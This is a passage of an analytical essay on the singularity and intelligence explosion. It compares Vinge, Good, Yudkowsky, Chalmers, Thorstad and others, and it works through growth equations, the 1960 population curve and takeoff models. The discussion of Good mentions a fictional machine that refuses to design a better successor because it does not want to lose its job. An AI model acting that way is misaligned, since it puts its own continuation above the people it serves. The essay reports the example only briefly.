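In a post of 7 September 1998, *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson took this as a concession. He wrote that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, and that the milder description was hard to object to. He still thought the timing was radical. Most thoughtful people, in his view, would agree that a billion years of progress could produce a world very difficult to picture now, but Vinge expected such a world within a few years of the first superhuman machines.

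Nine days later, in *Singularity: Vinge responds* (1998), Vinge added that his two points left the form of the post-human world "not at all specified or restricted". Hanson gave up, replying that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans" (in the selected posts that open with Finney, 1998). This is a little unfair, because the mild form, which is close to Yudkowsky's core claim, does imply that the arrival of superhuman minds would be harder to understand than the Industrial Revolution was, and somebody could dispute that. But Hanson had found the weakness in Vinge's argument. Vinge could defend the mild form, which few people wanted to deny, but his support for the strong form was mainly an intuition.

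One participant had suggested that the singularity is really a horizon, which moves away as people become smarter. Vinge conceded that "horizon" would be the better word for someone who became superhuman. He still preferred "singularity", partly because "horizon" sounded like earlier technological changes that ordinary human minds could adapt to. "Horizon" also suggested that the same person would arrive on the other side, whereas he compared the change to an early embryo becoming a child. If he was right about the enhanced person, the aftermath is unpredictable only to people who stay as they are.

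### What Vinge meant by "singularity"

Vinge's claim does not depend on any of the growth curves in the argument about accelerating change. He told several of the 1998 commentators that he did not expect anything to become infinite, and he thought the greatest weakness of the word "singularity" was that it suggested otherwise. He had borrowed the word from mathematics and general relativity, where it marks a point at which a simple model breaks down and people need a "more complicated description". Even this explanation allows for some kind of description.

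Yudkowsky's essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog credits Vinge with coining the word "singularity", but Vinge attributed the earliest use he knew of to von Neumann, in a conversation that Ulam recalled. He thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress that becomes too fast and too advanced to follow. Vinge himself considered the creation of smarter-than-human minds essential. Without such minds, he wrote in 1993, people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". That world would be confusing, but humans would still make the decisions.

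### Was it absolute?

Vinge came closest to the 2007 essay's "absolutely unpredictable" in an interview, *Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 1995), where he said he used the word "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". In the 1997 interview he called the change "essentially unknowable". He was often more careful after the exchange with Hanson and the others, and in 2001 he told the magazine *Locus* that the future would be "in some sense unknowable". However, when he annotated the 1993 essay in 2003, he left the opaque wall and the discarded models as they were. The annotated version appears in *The Transhumanist Reader* as *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013).

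In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) told an audience of computer professionals that what comes after the singularity is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than previous technological advances". He used nearly the same phrase five months later in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (Vinge, 2005). "Less predictable" leaves room for some prediction, but he did not sound hopeful about how much. In the April talk he compared his own thoughts on software after the singularity to a tadpole's speculations about wetlands management, and said that such speculation "naturally goes beyond futurology into fantasy". He also advised the audience not to trust any extrapolated trend, "however sophisticated", and to work out several scenarios instead. His own four scenarios were the singularity, a collapse of semiconductor technology, an end to improvements in computing,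 and governments using computing to enforce the law everywhere.

Vinge still used the stronger language in *Superhuman Imagination*, a Reason interview from the same year as Yudkowsky's essay. He says that events beyond the singularity are as unimaginable to people "as opera is to a flatworm".

In notes for a talk at an AI conference, Vinge (2010) asked whether people had learned anything more about the world after the singularity. He thought they had not, because the most powerful minds in it would be beyond human intelligence. He called the run-up a "more tractable question", so he still placed the limit on prediction at the singularity itself. The rise of humans was still the most recent parallel, but he now saw a closer one in the Cambrian Explosion, when a great variety of complex life forms appeared about half a billion years ago. This comparison gives a different reason for uncertainty,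 because an observer would have to foresee many new kinds of mind. Vinge did not know whether the first to arrive would prevent the others from developing. Later in the talk, he nevertheless forecast that life after the singularity should welcome the continued presence of ordinary humans, as a backup in case of disaster.

The view that the future becomes "absolutely unpredictable" was therefore not Vinge's settled position, though Yudkowsky did not invent it. Vinge recognized a strong version of his claim, leaned towards it by intuition and sometimes talked as if it were true. When critics pressed him for reasons, he defended only the comparison with earlier advances. A single correct prediction about the aftermath would refute the strong claim of 2007 without weakening the position Vinge was prepared to argue for.

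## The intelligence explosion: the case for runaway self-improvement

Vinge expected superhuman minds to create still smarter ones, and concluded that nobody could see what came next. The intelligence explosion school starts from the same feedback loop and forecasts that it will end in superintelligence. That forecast depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next.

### Good's argument

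I. J. Good was a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, put the argument in three sentences, which come to this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
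3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Steps 1 and 2 make step 3 hard to deny if "better" means better than anything people could design. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, explains why the machine could also improve on itself. If people designed the machine, and it is a better designer than any person, it can design something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, which gives a series of machines, each better than the last. This doesn't establish that there would be an explosion, because the improvements might be tiny.

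Good considered whether the machine would agree to design a better one. In one science fiction story, a machine refuses because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good answered that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. He also replied to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine as intelligent as a person would be pointless, since people can make human brains more easily by having children. Good thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build such a machine could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. This is a guess about how much intelligence extra resources produce, which is largely what the later debate is about.

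Good's forecast drew on all three schools. He thought someone would more likely than not build the machine in the twentieth century, and expected it to transform society "in an unimaginable way". He was wrong about the date, but none of the five steps depends on it.

### Closing the loop

Yudkowsky's version doesn't require a machine, or a mind that surpasses people at everything. In a five-minute talk from 2007, he asks the audience to think of intelligence as what separates humans from chimpanzees, rather than professors from everybody else. Intelligence in this sense is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. People with implants that make them smarter would probably design better implants, and the next generation of users would improve them further. The purest case is an AI that rewrites its own code.

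Yudkowsky's longest treatment of the subject, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), argues that Good assumed far more than the argument needs. Natural selection produced human intelligence without being able to do computer science, so an AI might start an explosion by making cruder improvements than human experts would, but many more of them. It could also be excellent at computer science and poor at charming people. Yudkowsky's rough upper limit on the ability needed to start an explosion is an AI with the abilities of the mathematician John von Neumann, running fast and in many copies. If even that AI could not build something better than itself, neither could people.

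The talk also compares the process to a pen balanced on one end, which falls the rest of the way as soon as it tilts. "If you can improve intelligence even a little, the process accelerates," he says. This conclusion is hasty, because some feedback loops die out. The chain reaction is a better comparison because it can either die out or accelerate, whereas a balanced pen falls after any tilt, however small.

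### The chain reaction

Suppose that each improvement triggers k further improvements on average. A single improvement then leads to k more in the first round, k² in the second and so on. If k is below 1, the total is:

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

The total is 2 for k = 0.5, 10 for k = 0.9 and 100 for k = 0.99, and it has no limit if k is 1 or more. The core claim, that there is a positive feedback loop, is true even at k = 0.5, where the loop doubles the original gain and then stops. The strong claim requires k to be above 1.

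In the essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, Yudkowsky writes the condition for runaway self-improvement as ">1.000", and the decimal places matter. If each improvement leads to an average of 0.999 further improvements, the total is 1,000, but at 1.001 it is unlimited. Yet after the original improvement and the next 99 rounds, the first process has yielded about 95 improvements and the second about 105. An observer with slightly noisy data could watch for a long time without knowing which process was under way.

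The formula counts improvements but ignores their size. Suppose k is 1.1, but each improvement is 80 percent as large as the one that triggered it. The number of improvements grows without limit, while the total gain levels off at about 8.3 times the first improvement. Yudkowsky deals with this by specifying improvements "of similar magnitude", which is an extra assumption.

The formula also leaves out time. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes twice as long as the one before, ten rounds take 1,023 years. With k at 1.1, the process is still runaway by the formula, but it is too slow to call an explosion. Ord similarly points out that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time per round shrinks rapidly towards zero.

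The first nuclear reactor shows how much the time per round can matter. In December 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team started a chain reaction in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago. According to Yudkowsky, k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down after 28 minutes. Doubling took this long because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerge late, when the products of the first fissions break up. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediate, or "prompt", neutrons alone, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. A doubling at that value of k takes about 1,155 rounds in both cases, but each round would have been 1,200 times shorter with prompt neutrons alone.

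Yudkowsky applies the lesson to investment. An investor who earns 0.1 percent an hour and keeps reinvesting the returns ends the year with about 6,300 times the original sum, which is far better than a hundredfold annual return even though the hourly rate sounds worse. He therefore expects a self-improving AI to work first on its own software and on computers that it can rent, because a new chip factory takes years to pay off.

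### Returns on reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky uses the nuclear pile to ask how much intelligence a mind gains when it uses its intelligence to become more intelligent. He says he doesn't mean it as an argument by analogy. He describes three possible answers to the question.

In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Many problems in computer science require exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so w units of work might return only log w units of improvement. In base ten, a thousand units of work would return 3 units of improvement. Adding those 3 to the original thousand raises the return to about 3.0013, and further rounds add almost nothing. In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy. AI gradually takes over more of the work, and growth speeds up without runaway improvement in any single system. Yudkowsky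 attributes roughly this view to Robin Hanson, who has predicted that the economy would reach a doubling time of between a month and a year. In the "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the returns come quickly.

He believes in the third, and his main evidence is human evolution. If gains in intelligence became exponentially harder, each step in our ancestry should have taken far longer than the one before. But it did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Brain size also supports his view. A human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If better wiring had made extra brain tissue less useful, our ancestors' brains should have shrunk to save energy, but they grew.

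Natural selection improved brains, but those brains did not design the next ones. Yudkowsky asks what happens if we "fold in" that curve of progress, so that the mind being improved also does the improving. If steady pressure to improve produced steady progress, pressure that grows with each success should produce accelerating progress. He expects that few systems will improve themselves slowly for long, and that most will either get stuck, like every AI he knew of in 2013, or begin improving rapidly.

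This is a reasonable argument, but it rests on a single evolutionary history, and Yudkowsky admits that its returns are hard to quantify. He also thinks that the pressure for intelligence probably increased during human evolution. If so, later periods involved more effort than earlier periods of the same length, and the returns on that effort were lower than they appear from the dates alone. The evidence counts strongly against a fizzle in which each equal step needs ten times as much effort as the one before, but it is much weaker for distinguishing a slow combustion from an explosion.

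The paper also takes up Kurzweil's view that computing power will keep growing along its old curve once machines do the research. In a conversation in 2001, Kurzweil seemed to suggest that progress would get harder at the same rate as the minds doing the research got better. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match, and expected faster engineers to push progress above the curve. In a naive calculation, if computers double in speed every 18 months and then take over the research, the next doublings take 18 months, 9 months, 4.5 months and so on, and the speed reaches infinity after three years. Yudkowsky doesn't believe these figures, and he expects better algorithms to matter more than speed, but he does believe that progress would become much faster.

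### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

Chalmers turns Good's argument into one whose weakest point is easy to find. "AI" in his terms means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" means one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" means one as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. The argument is:

1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
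3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++, before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Every line of his argument carries the condition "absent defeaters", which are things that stop intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a war, a ban or a lack of motivation. He considers a lack of motivation the most likely obstacle. His claim is therefore more cautious than Yudkowsky's strong claim, in which the ascent happens without any such condition.

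Premise 3 describes the explosion, and it depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that any gain in intelligence brings at least a proportional gain in skill at designing intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, intelligence increases a hundredfold within 49 generations. The thesis only has to hold for one kind of mind that people can build, and only for enough generations to reach AI++.

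Without the thesis, the argument fails even if every machine designs a better one. Suppose that a gain of 10 percent leads to a gain of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. However long the series continues, no machine in it is more than about 21 percent better than the first. If the gains shrink more slowly, to a half, a third and then a quarter of the original 10 percent, and so on, there is no ceiling, but intelligence takes about 60 billion billion generations to rise a hundredfold.

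Chalmers replies that a 10 percent gain in intelligence would probably bring breakthroughs worth more than 10 percent in the next generation. He gives the example of Turing, whose relatively small difference from an average person led to the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance". He adds that even if the gains in intelligence shrink, a large increase in speed would have some of the same effects. He treats speed separately because a mind could become faster without becoming more intelligent.

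He also points out that the argument depends on how one measures intelligence, since the thesis can be true on one scale and false on another, such as a logarithmic version of the first. He offers an alternative that doesn't rely on general intelligence. If programming ability, for example, helps to create systems with more programming ability, then it will explode, and other abilities will explode with it to the extent that they are linked to it. The ability to do science might be closely linked to programming ability, though wisdom might not be.

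### Do ideas get too hard to find?

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the growth assumptions. In a working paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he called them "implausible". In the published version (2024) he calls them "undersupported", which is easier to defend, although he still thinks it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false. The hypothesis he rejects is that intelligence will undergo sustained, accelerating growth until machines are orders of magnitude beyond humans. That is close to Yudkowsky's strong claim, and the core claim could be true even if Thorstad is right.

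Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Moore's Law held between 1971 and 2014 only because spending on research rose enormously. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold over that period. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same decline, because the difficulty lies in the problem, not in the people working on it. Small losses of productivity would add up over many rounds of self-improvement.

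He also objects that Chalmers's example of Turing is a single case from the beginning of computing, when most of the discoveries in the field had yet to be made. The objection is fair, and it leaves the proportionality thesis with little direct support.

The best reply is that although ideas get harder to find, a feedback loop also increases the effort spent finding them, so progress can speed up even as productivity, the output per unit of effort, falls. Thorstad acknowledges in a footnote that his point concerns fixed research inputs and that some models of explosive growth already include falling productivity. In his own example, chips went through about 21 doublings from 1971 to 2014 while research productivity fell 18-fold, which means that each doubling took only about 14 percent more effort than the last. If the researchers had been programs running on the chips, each doubling would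 have allowed twice as many of them to run, when only 14 percent more were needed to keep up the pace, so the loop would have sped up despite the fall in productivity.

The reply fails if doubling the computing power adds less than 14 percent to useful research, and two of Thorstad's other arguments are reasons to think it might. The first is that progress can be limited by its slowest part. If a tenth of the work cannot go any faster, the whole can never go more than ten times as fast, and chip factories and mines are hard to speed up. The second is that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. But the chess scale is logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. This is Chalmers's problem of measurement again. The relevant measure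 for the loop is how much research gets done, so data on whether AI has sped up AI research are more direct evidence than data on drugs or chess.

Thorstad has a stronger argument when he warns against assuming that fast growth will last. In a famous 1960 model, the world's population grew hyperbolically and reached infinity in 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion. Good was wrong to call the explosion unquestionable, since k could fall below 1 long before machines reach superintelligence, although the fishing argument does not show that it will.

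### What the strong claim commits its holder to

In the strong claim, Yudkowsky says that the loop runs away "though not necessarily on a smooth exponential pathway". This allows for an ordinary exponential, another smooth curve, or jumps and pauses. A chain reaction with a constant k and rounds of constant length is exactly exponential, and Fermi's reactor climbed steadily enough to have a doubling time. Fermi had calculated beforehand that the pile would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium bricks. Yudkowsky adds that nobody understands minds as well as Fermi understood uranium. That is a good reason to doubt any precise curve for self-improvement, but it doesn't imply that the curve is jagged.

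The strong claim is less flexible about pace. Under it, technological progress moves from the speed of human thought to the timescale of transistors. A processor performs billions of steps a second, while a neuron needs at least a thousandth of a second to recover after firing. Even so, Yudkowsky writes in the 2013 paper that an AI might take seconds, days, months or years to get from sustained self-improvement to superintelligence.

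The claim also holds that superintelligence will arrive before self-improvement reaches physical limits, so it rules out infinite growth. It requires human brains to be far below those limits, and in speed at least they are. Signals travel along nerves at less than a millionth of the speed of light, and Yudkowsky estimates that thought could run a million times faster without exotic hardware.

Anyone who accepts the strong claim thus believes that superintelligence will arise, that technology will advance at the pace of machines, and that physical limits will eventually stop the rise. These are very general forecasts about the period that Vinge described as hidden behind an opaque wall. They don't cover what the new minds will want, which Yudkowsky thinks will depend on how people design the first of them. They don't include a date for the intelligence explosion either, and in 2013 he listed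 that date among the things people probably cannot know in advance.

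## Can self-improvement follow a smooth curve?

Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both expect machines to take over the design of better machines. Kurzweil thinks this will keep computing on its old curve, and Yudkowsky thinks it will push progress far above it. They cannot both be right about computing once machines take over the design. But a system that improves itself can follow a smooth curve of its own, so the two schools conflict only on some readings of "smooth".

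### Where the old trend came from

Yudkowsky's argument starts from the cause of Moore's Law. Chips improve because engineers think, run experiments and build tools until they have solved the next set of problems. His 2008 blog post *Sustained Strong Recursion* compares two hypotheses, that chips improve exponentially with calendar time and that they improve exponentially with the time researchers spend working. As long as all the researchers have human brains, a year of research takes a year, so both hypotheses fit every past observation equally well. They make different predictions once the researchers are programs running on the chips they design. Yudkowsky's naive calculation for that case reaches infinity after three years.

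In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky adds that nobody has directly measured how hard each generation of chips was to design, and that people know only how quickly human engineers did it. He thinks it would take a "miraculous irregularity" for the work to become much harder just as machines took it over.

He compares the problem to one that the economist Robert Lucas described in 1976. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. When the US central bank tried to use this relationship by letting inflation rise, employers and workers came to expect inflation. The relationship then shifted, because it had depended on how people behaved under the old policy. Similarly, Moore's Law may depend on engineers who think at human speed.

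Robin Hanson distrusts this kind of reasoning because nobody can measure "difficulty" the way they can count transistors, and because people forecast badly when they reason from the details of a case instead of from the record of similar ones. By his reasoning, someone who wants to know when they will finish their Christmas shopping should ask when they finished last year. Yudkowsky answers that this works for Christmas shopping because each year is much like the last. Forecasters also disagree about which precedents resemble the arrival of machine researchers. Kurzweil chooses Moore's Law, while Hanson chooses the beginnings of farming and industry.

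Hanson's objection is a good reason to distrust exact figures, and Yudkowsky concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. But the objection is a weaker reason to expect no change. Someone who thinks that minds running a million times faster would still need 18 months for each generation of chips has to explain the delay. Factories and experiments might cause it, and Yudkowsky avoids this problem in his example only by assuming that robots and sensors speed up too.

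### Is the feedback already in the trend?

A common reply is that engineers have used computers to design computers for decades, so the old curve already includes the feedback. Yudkowsky attributes this reply to Tim Tyler, a regular commenter, who said he hadn't put it quite that way but was happy to defend a similar view. Kurzweil's equations also include such feedback from the start.

Yudkowsky imagines that in 2008 the chip maker Intel had to use computers from 1998, or received sealed computers from 2018. If the feedback were strong, Moore's Law would slow to a crawl with the old computers and race ahead with the new ones. He guesses that the doubling time would change from 18 months to about 19 or 17, because salaries and factories limit Intel more than computing does, though he admits that he has never worked there.

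One commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on a computer from 1998. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines together, though he allowed that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a problem. Even if the commenter is right, the objection shows only that engineers need a certain amount of computing, just as a factory needs electricity. Doubling the factory's electricity supply doesn't double its output. The imaginary gift from 2018 is therefore the better test of a runaway loop, because it concerns what engineers would gain from more computing.

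Hanson objected that some feedback loops never speed up growth, even though each part encourages the next. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that if returns were poor enough, a self-improving system would progress more slowly than one that people improve at a steady pace. Whether self-improvement speeds up growth therefore depends on how strong the feedback is.

### One equation for weak and strong feedback

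The simplest equation that allows for any strength of feedback is:

dA/dt = kA^(1+b)

A is the system's ability, t is time and k sets the overall speed. The returns exponent, b, says how the growth rate changes as ability rises. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate is kA^b. When b is not zero, the time needed to get from A to 2A is:

T = (1 − 2^(−b)) / (bkA^b)

Each time A doubles, A^b is multiplied by 2^b, so the next doubling takes 2^(−b) times as long as the last. If b is above zero, the doubling times add up to a finite total, which is the first doubling time divided by 1 − 2^(−b). With a first doubling of 12 months, the equation gives:

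| Returns exponent b | First four doublings, in months | Time until the formula reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | Never |
| 0 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Never |
| 0.1 | 12, 11.2, 10.4, 9.7 | About 15 years |
| 0.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | About 41 months |
| 1 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | 24 months |

At b = −0.5, ability still rises without limit, roughly as the square of the time, but the growth rate keeps falling. Every row describes a smooth curve, with no jump in ability or in the growth rate before any point where ability becomes infinite. Growth with b = 0.1 is hard to distinguish from exponential growth (b = 0) at first. The first ten doublings take about 90 months at b = 0.1, compared with 120 at b = 0.

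Yudkowsky's example of researchers who run on their own chips is the case b = 1, because their speed of work rises in proportion to the speed of the chips. His guess about Intel implies that b is only about 0.012, since ten years of Moore's Law make computers about 100 times faster but would shorten the doubling time only from 18 months to 17. Starting from an 18-month doubling, the formula would take about 175 years to reach infinity at that value, compared with three years at b = 1. On these figures, Tyler is right that feedback already exists, but this feedback is far too weak to show what would happen if machines did all the research.

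Kurzweil's double exponential growth is faster than growth with b = 0 but eventually slower than growth with any b above zero. Kendiukhov's *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) shows that self-improvement would produce double exponential growth if the growth rate rose with the logarithm of the machine's ability. A self-improving system could therefore follow Kurzweil's curve, though his analogy with networks is a weak reason to expect it.

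### Three meanings of "smooth"

"Smooth" can mean that a curve has no jumps, so ability passes through every level on its way up. It can also mean that the doubling time stays the same, or that a forecaster can extend the curve correctly from past data. A curve can be smooth in one sense but not the others. Growth with b = 1 has no jumps, but its doubling time keeps halving. Savings that earn 3 percent for ten years and 5 percent after that never jump in value, but nobody could predict the second rate from the first ten years of data.

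An intelligence explosion can follow a smooth curve. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) defines it by its speed, as AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. The doubling time has to shorten, but it doesn't have to keep shrinking. If machines cut it from 18 months to a week and it then stayed at a week, most people would still call that an explosion.

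The conflict with accelerating change is therefore mainly about prediction. The strong claim, as described in the essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, is that smooth curves allow forecasts of "fair precision". A forecaster who applies this claim to computing after the threshold assumes that data from the human period show how fast machines will progress. Yudkowsky denies this, and thinks the old curve gives only a lower limit on their speed. His view contradicts that forecast even if the explosion follows a simple equation.

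### What data from before the change can show

Kendiukhov models the change from human to machine research in two stages. While people are the engineers, the growth rate of AI depends on human ability, I, which stays the same:

dA/dt = kIA

This is exponential growth. When the AI reaches human ability, it becomes the engineer, and A replaces I:

dA/dt = kA²

The second stage is hyperbolic, with b = 1. Kendiukhov uses processor speed, which doubles every 18 months, as a crude measure of AI's ability, and assumes that people start 100 times ahead. The AI catches up after about ten years, and the formula reaches infinity about 2.2 years later. The growth rate starts to rise when the AI takes over, but it doesn't jump, because A equals I at that moment and both equations give the same rate.

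Other exponents can follow the same human period. If the growth rate is again unchanged at the handover, the possibilities include:

| Returns exponent after the handover | Doublings before it, in months | Next three doublings, in months | Time from handover to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 18, 18, 18 | 22, 30, 43 | Never |
| 0 | 18, 18, 18 | 18, 18, 18 | Never |
| 0.5 | 18, 18, 18 | 15, 11, 8 | About 52 months |
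| 1 | 18, 18, 18 | 13, 6.5, 3 | About 26 months |

The records before the handover are identical, so no one could tell from the growth curve alone which row will follow. Kendiukhov similarly notes that some value of k will match the observed growth whatever the level of human ability.

The change may be visible earlier if machines take over gradually, as Kendiukhov also suggests. Suppose that people and machines contribute to research side by side:

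dA/dt = kA(I + A)

When the machines contribute a tenth as much as the people, growth is 10 percent faster than before and the doubling time has fallen from 18 months to just over 16. The formula reaches infinity about five years later, and 18 months after the two contributions become equal. A forecaster who can measure growth to within 10 percent would therefore get about five years' warning, but only because the machines had already begun to change the trend.

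Records of research effort can reveal more than the growth curve alone. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) uses an equation from the economics of growth:

dA/dt = A^(1−β)E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labor. The exponent λ measures how strongly extra labor speeds up research, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research and E rises in proportion to A, the returns exponent is λ − β.

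During the human period, if E grows at a steady rate, A's growth rate settles at λ/β times that rate. If software improved twice as fast as research labor grew, that would imply that λ is twice β, so b would be above zero and the loop would speed up. But the ratio doesn't show how large b is. Values of 1 and 0.5 for λ and β fit the same record as 0.5 and 0.25, though the first pair gives b = 0.5 and the second gives b = 0.25. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the formula reaches infinity in about 41 months with b = 0.5 and about 75 months with b = 0.25.

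Even the direction of the effect is less certain than this suggests. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that the usual models assume research can absorb any number of workers. A robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers join the team, because they have to test one improvement before they can design the next. A project can use only so much labor at any given time, and better tools for dividing and coordinating work raise that limit.

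If these tools improve at least as fast as research labor grows, the usual result holds. If they improve more slowly, the explosion may take longer, or automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so history provides little evidence about the ceiling. He still thinks automation will probably produce a technological explosion, and notes that AI researchers could become more capable as well as more numerous.

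### The population curve of 1960

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a famous example of a smooth curve that failed. They argued in the journal *Science* that people cooperate and copy one another's innovations, so a larger population can grow faster. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, they fitted their formula to 24 estimates of world population between the year 0 and 1958, and found an exponent of about 1. The result was:

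Population = 179 billion / (years left)^0.99

The years left run out on Friday, 13 November 2026, when the formula reaches infinity. It typically missed the historical estimates by only about 7 percent, and it did well for decades afterwards. Umpleby published a note in *Science* in 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms found that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994. It fell behind around 2000, as *End of the world in 2026?* notes, and the gap then widened very quickly:

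| Start of year | Population by the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2010 | 11 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion |

The growth rate departed from the formula's predicted path before the total fell behind. Under the formula, the rate should have risen from 1.5 percent a year in 1960 to 3.7 percent in 2000, but it peaked at a little over 2 percent in the 1960s and then fell. The total stayed ahead of the formula for more than two decades after that peak because growth in the 1960s had been faster than the formula required.

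Alexander (2019), in *1960*, attributes the failure to a break in the feedback loop. More people had produced more technology, which had supported more people. In the 1960s population growth began to slow, so technical progress no longer led to a faster-growing supply of researchers. Alexander suggests that AI could repair the loop by turning money into researchers. The break slowed growth, whereas Yudkowsky expects machine researchers to speed it up, but either change would make forecasts from the old curve wrong.

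Some of the precision was also misleading from the start. According to the page that dates the break to around 2000, a version of the formula with a different exponent and a final date near 2100 also fits reasonably well, so a close fit to the past didn't establish the date.

The same kind of curve is still used in economics. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a version with random shocks to estimates of gross world product, the total output of the world economy, since 10,000 BCE. He estimated the returns exponent at 0.55, so each doubling of output should take about 68 percent as long as the last. In the fitted model, the median date for output to become infinite is 2047, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69. Infinite output would break the laws of physics, so Roodman takes the result only as a sign that growth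 may be less stable than economists assume, and could speed up greatly or collapse.

The tiny probability is little guide to the future, because it assumes the model is correct. Hanson had already described two million years of output as a series of exponential stages, each faster than the last. The long record can therefore support either a single accelerating curve or a few separate shifts. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* argues that a model like Roodman's probably exaggerates how much innovation drove growth before modern times, and so gives less reason to expect another explosion.

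### A gradual explosion

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects an intelligence explosion to begin gradually. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* quotes him as agreeing with the central thesis of Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, despite disagreeing with many of its claims. According to AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, he considers an explosion "very likely" and predicts hyperbolic growth.

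Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles within a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, according to AI Impacts, which has studied historical precedents for such a change. Even a slow takeoff would be much faster than recent growth. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 percent a year, whereas world output took about 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

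A hyperbolic curve can pass this test. With b = 1, successive doublings take four years, two years and one year. With Roodman's exponent of 0.55, they take about 4, 2.7, 1.9, 1.3 and 0.9 years. Any exponent up to 2 passes, because the doubling after the four-year one takes at least a year. With b = 3, that next doubling would take six months, so a one-year doubling would begin before the four-year doubling had ended.

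Christiano's forecast is consistent with the runaway growth in Yudkowsky's strong claim, since a self-improvement loop can start gradually and still run away, but it conflicts with Yudkowsky's expectation of a sudden start. A gradual start would also let forecasters see growth speeding up and revise their predictions. But they would still be using new data about machine research rather than extending the old trend.

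### Three loops with different delays

The growth equation assumes that every gain immediately helps to produce the next one. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a report from the research organization Forethought, looks at the delays. It separates AI's improvement into three feedback loops and expects AI to automate them in this order:

| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that progress speeds up from this loop alone | Chance when it joins the loops above |
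|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and training methods | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 50% |
| Chip technology | The design of chips and of the machines that make them | Many months to adapt factories and produce a stock of chips | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | The number of chip factories and chips | Years to build a factory | 80% | 90% |

The percentages are rough judgments that assume AI has fully automated the work and no regulation or conflict gets in the way. Progress speeds up if b is above zero, meaning that doubling a loop's inputs more than doubles its output. The chip production loop has the best odds because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, giving b = 0 even without new ideas. If the robots also improve their own design, b rises above zero, unless raw materials become too hard to extract.

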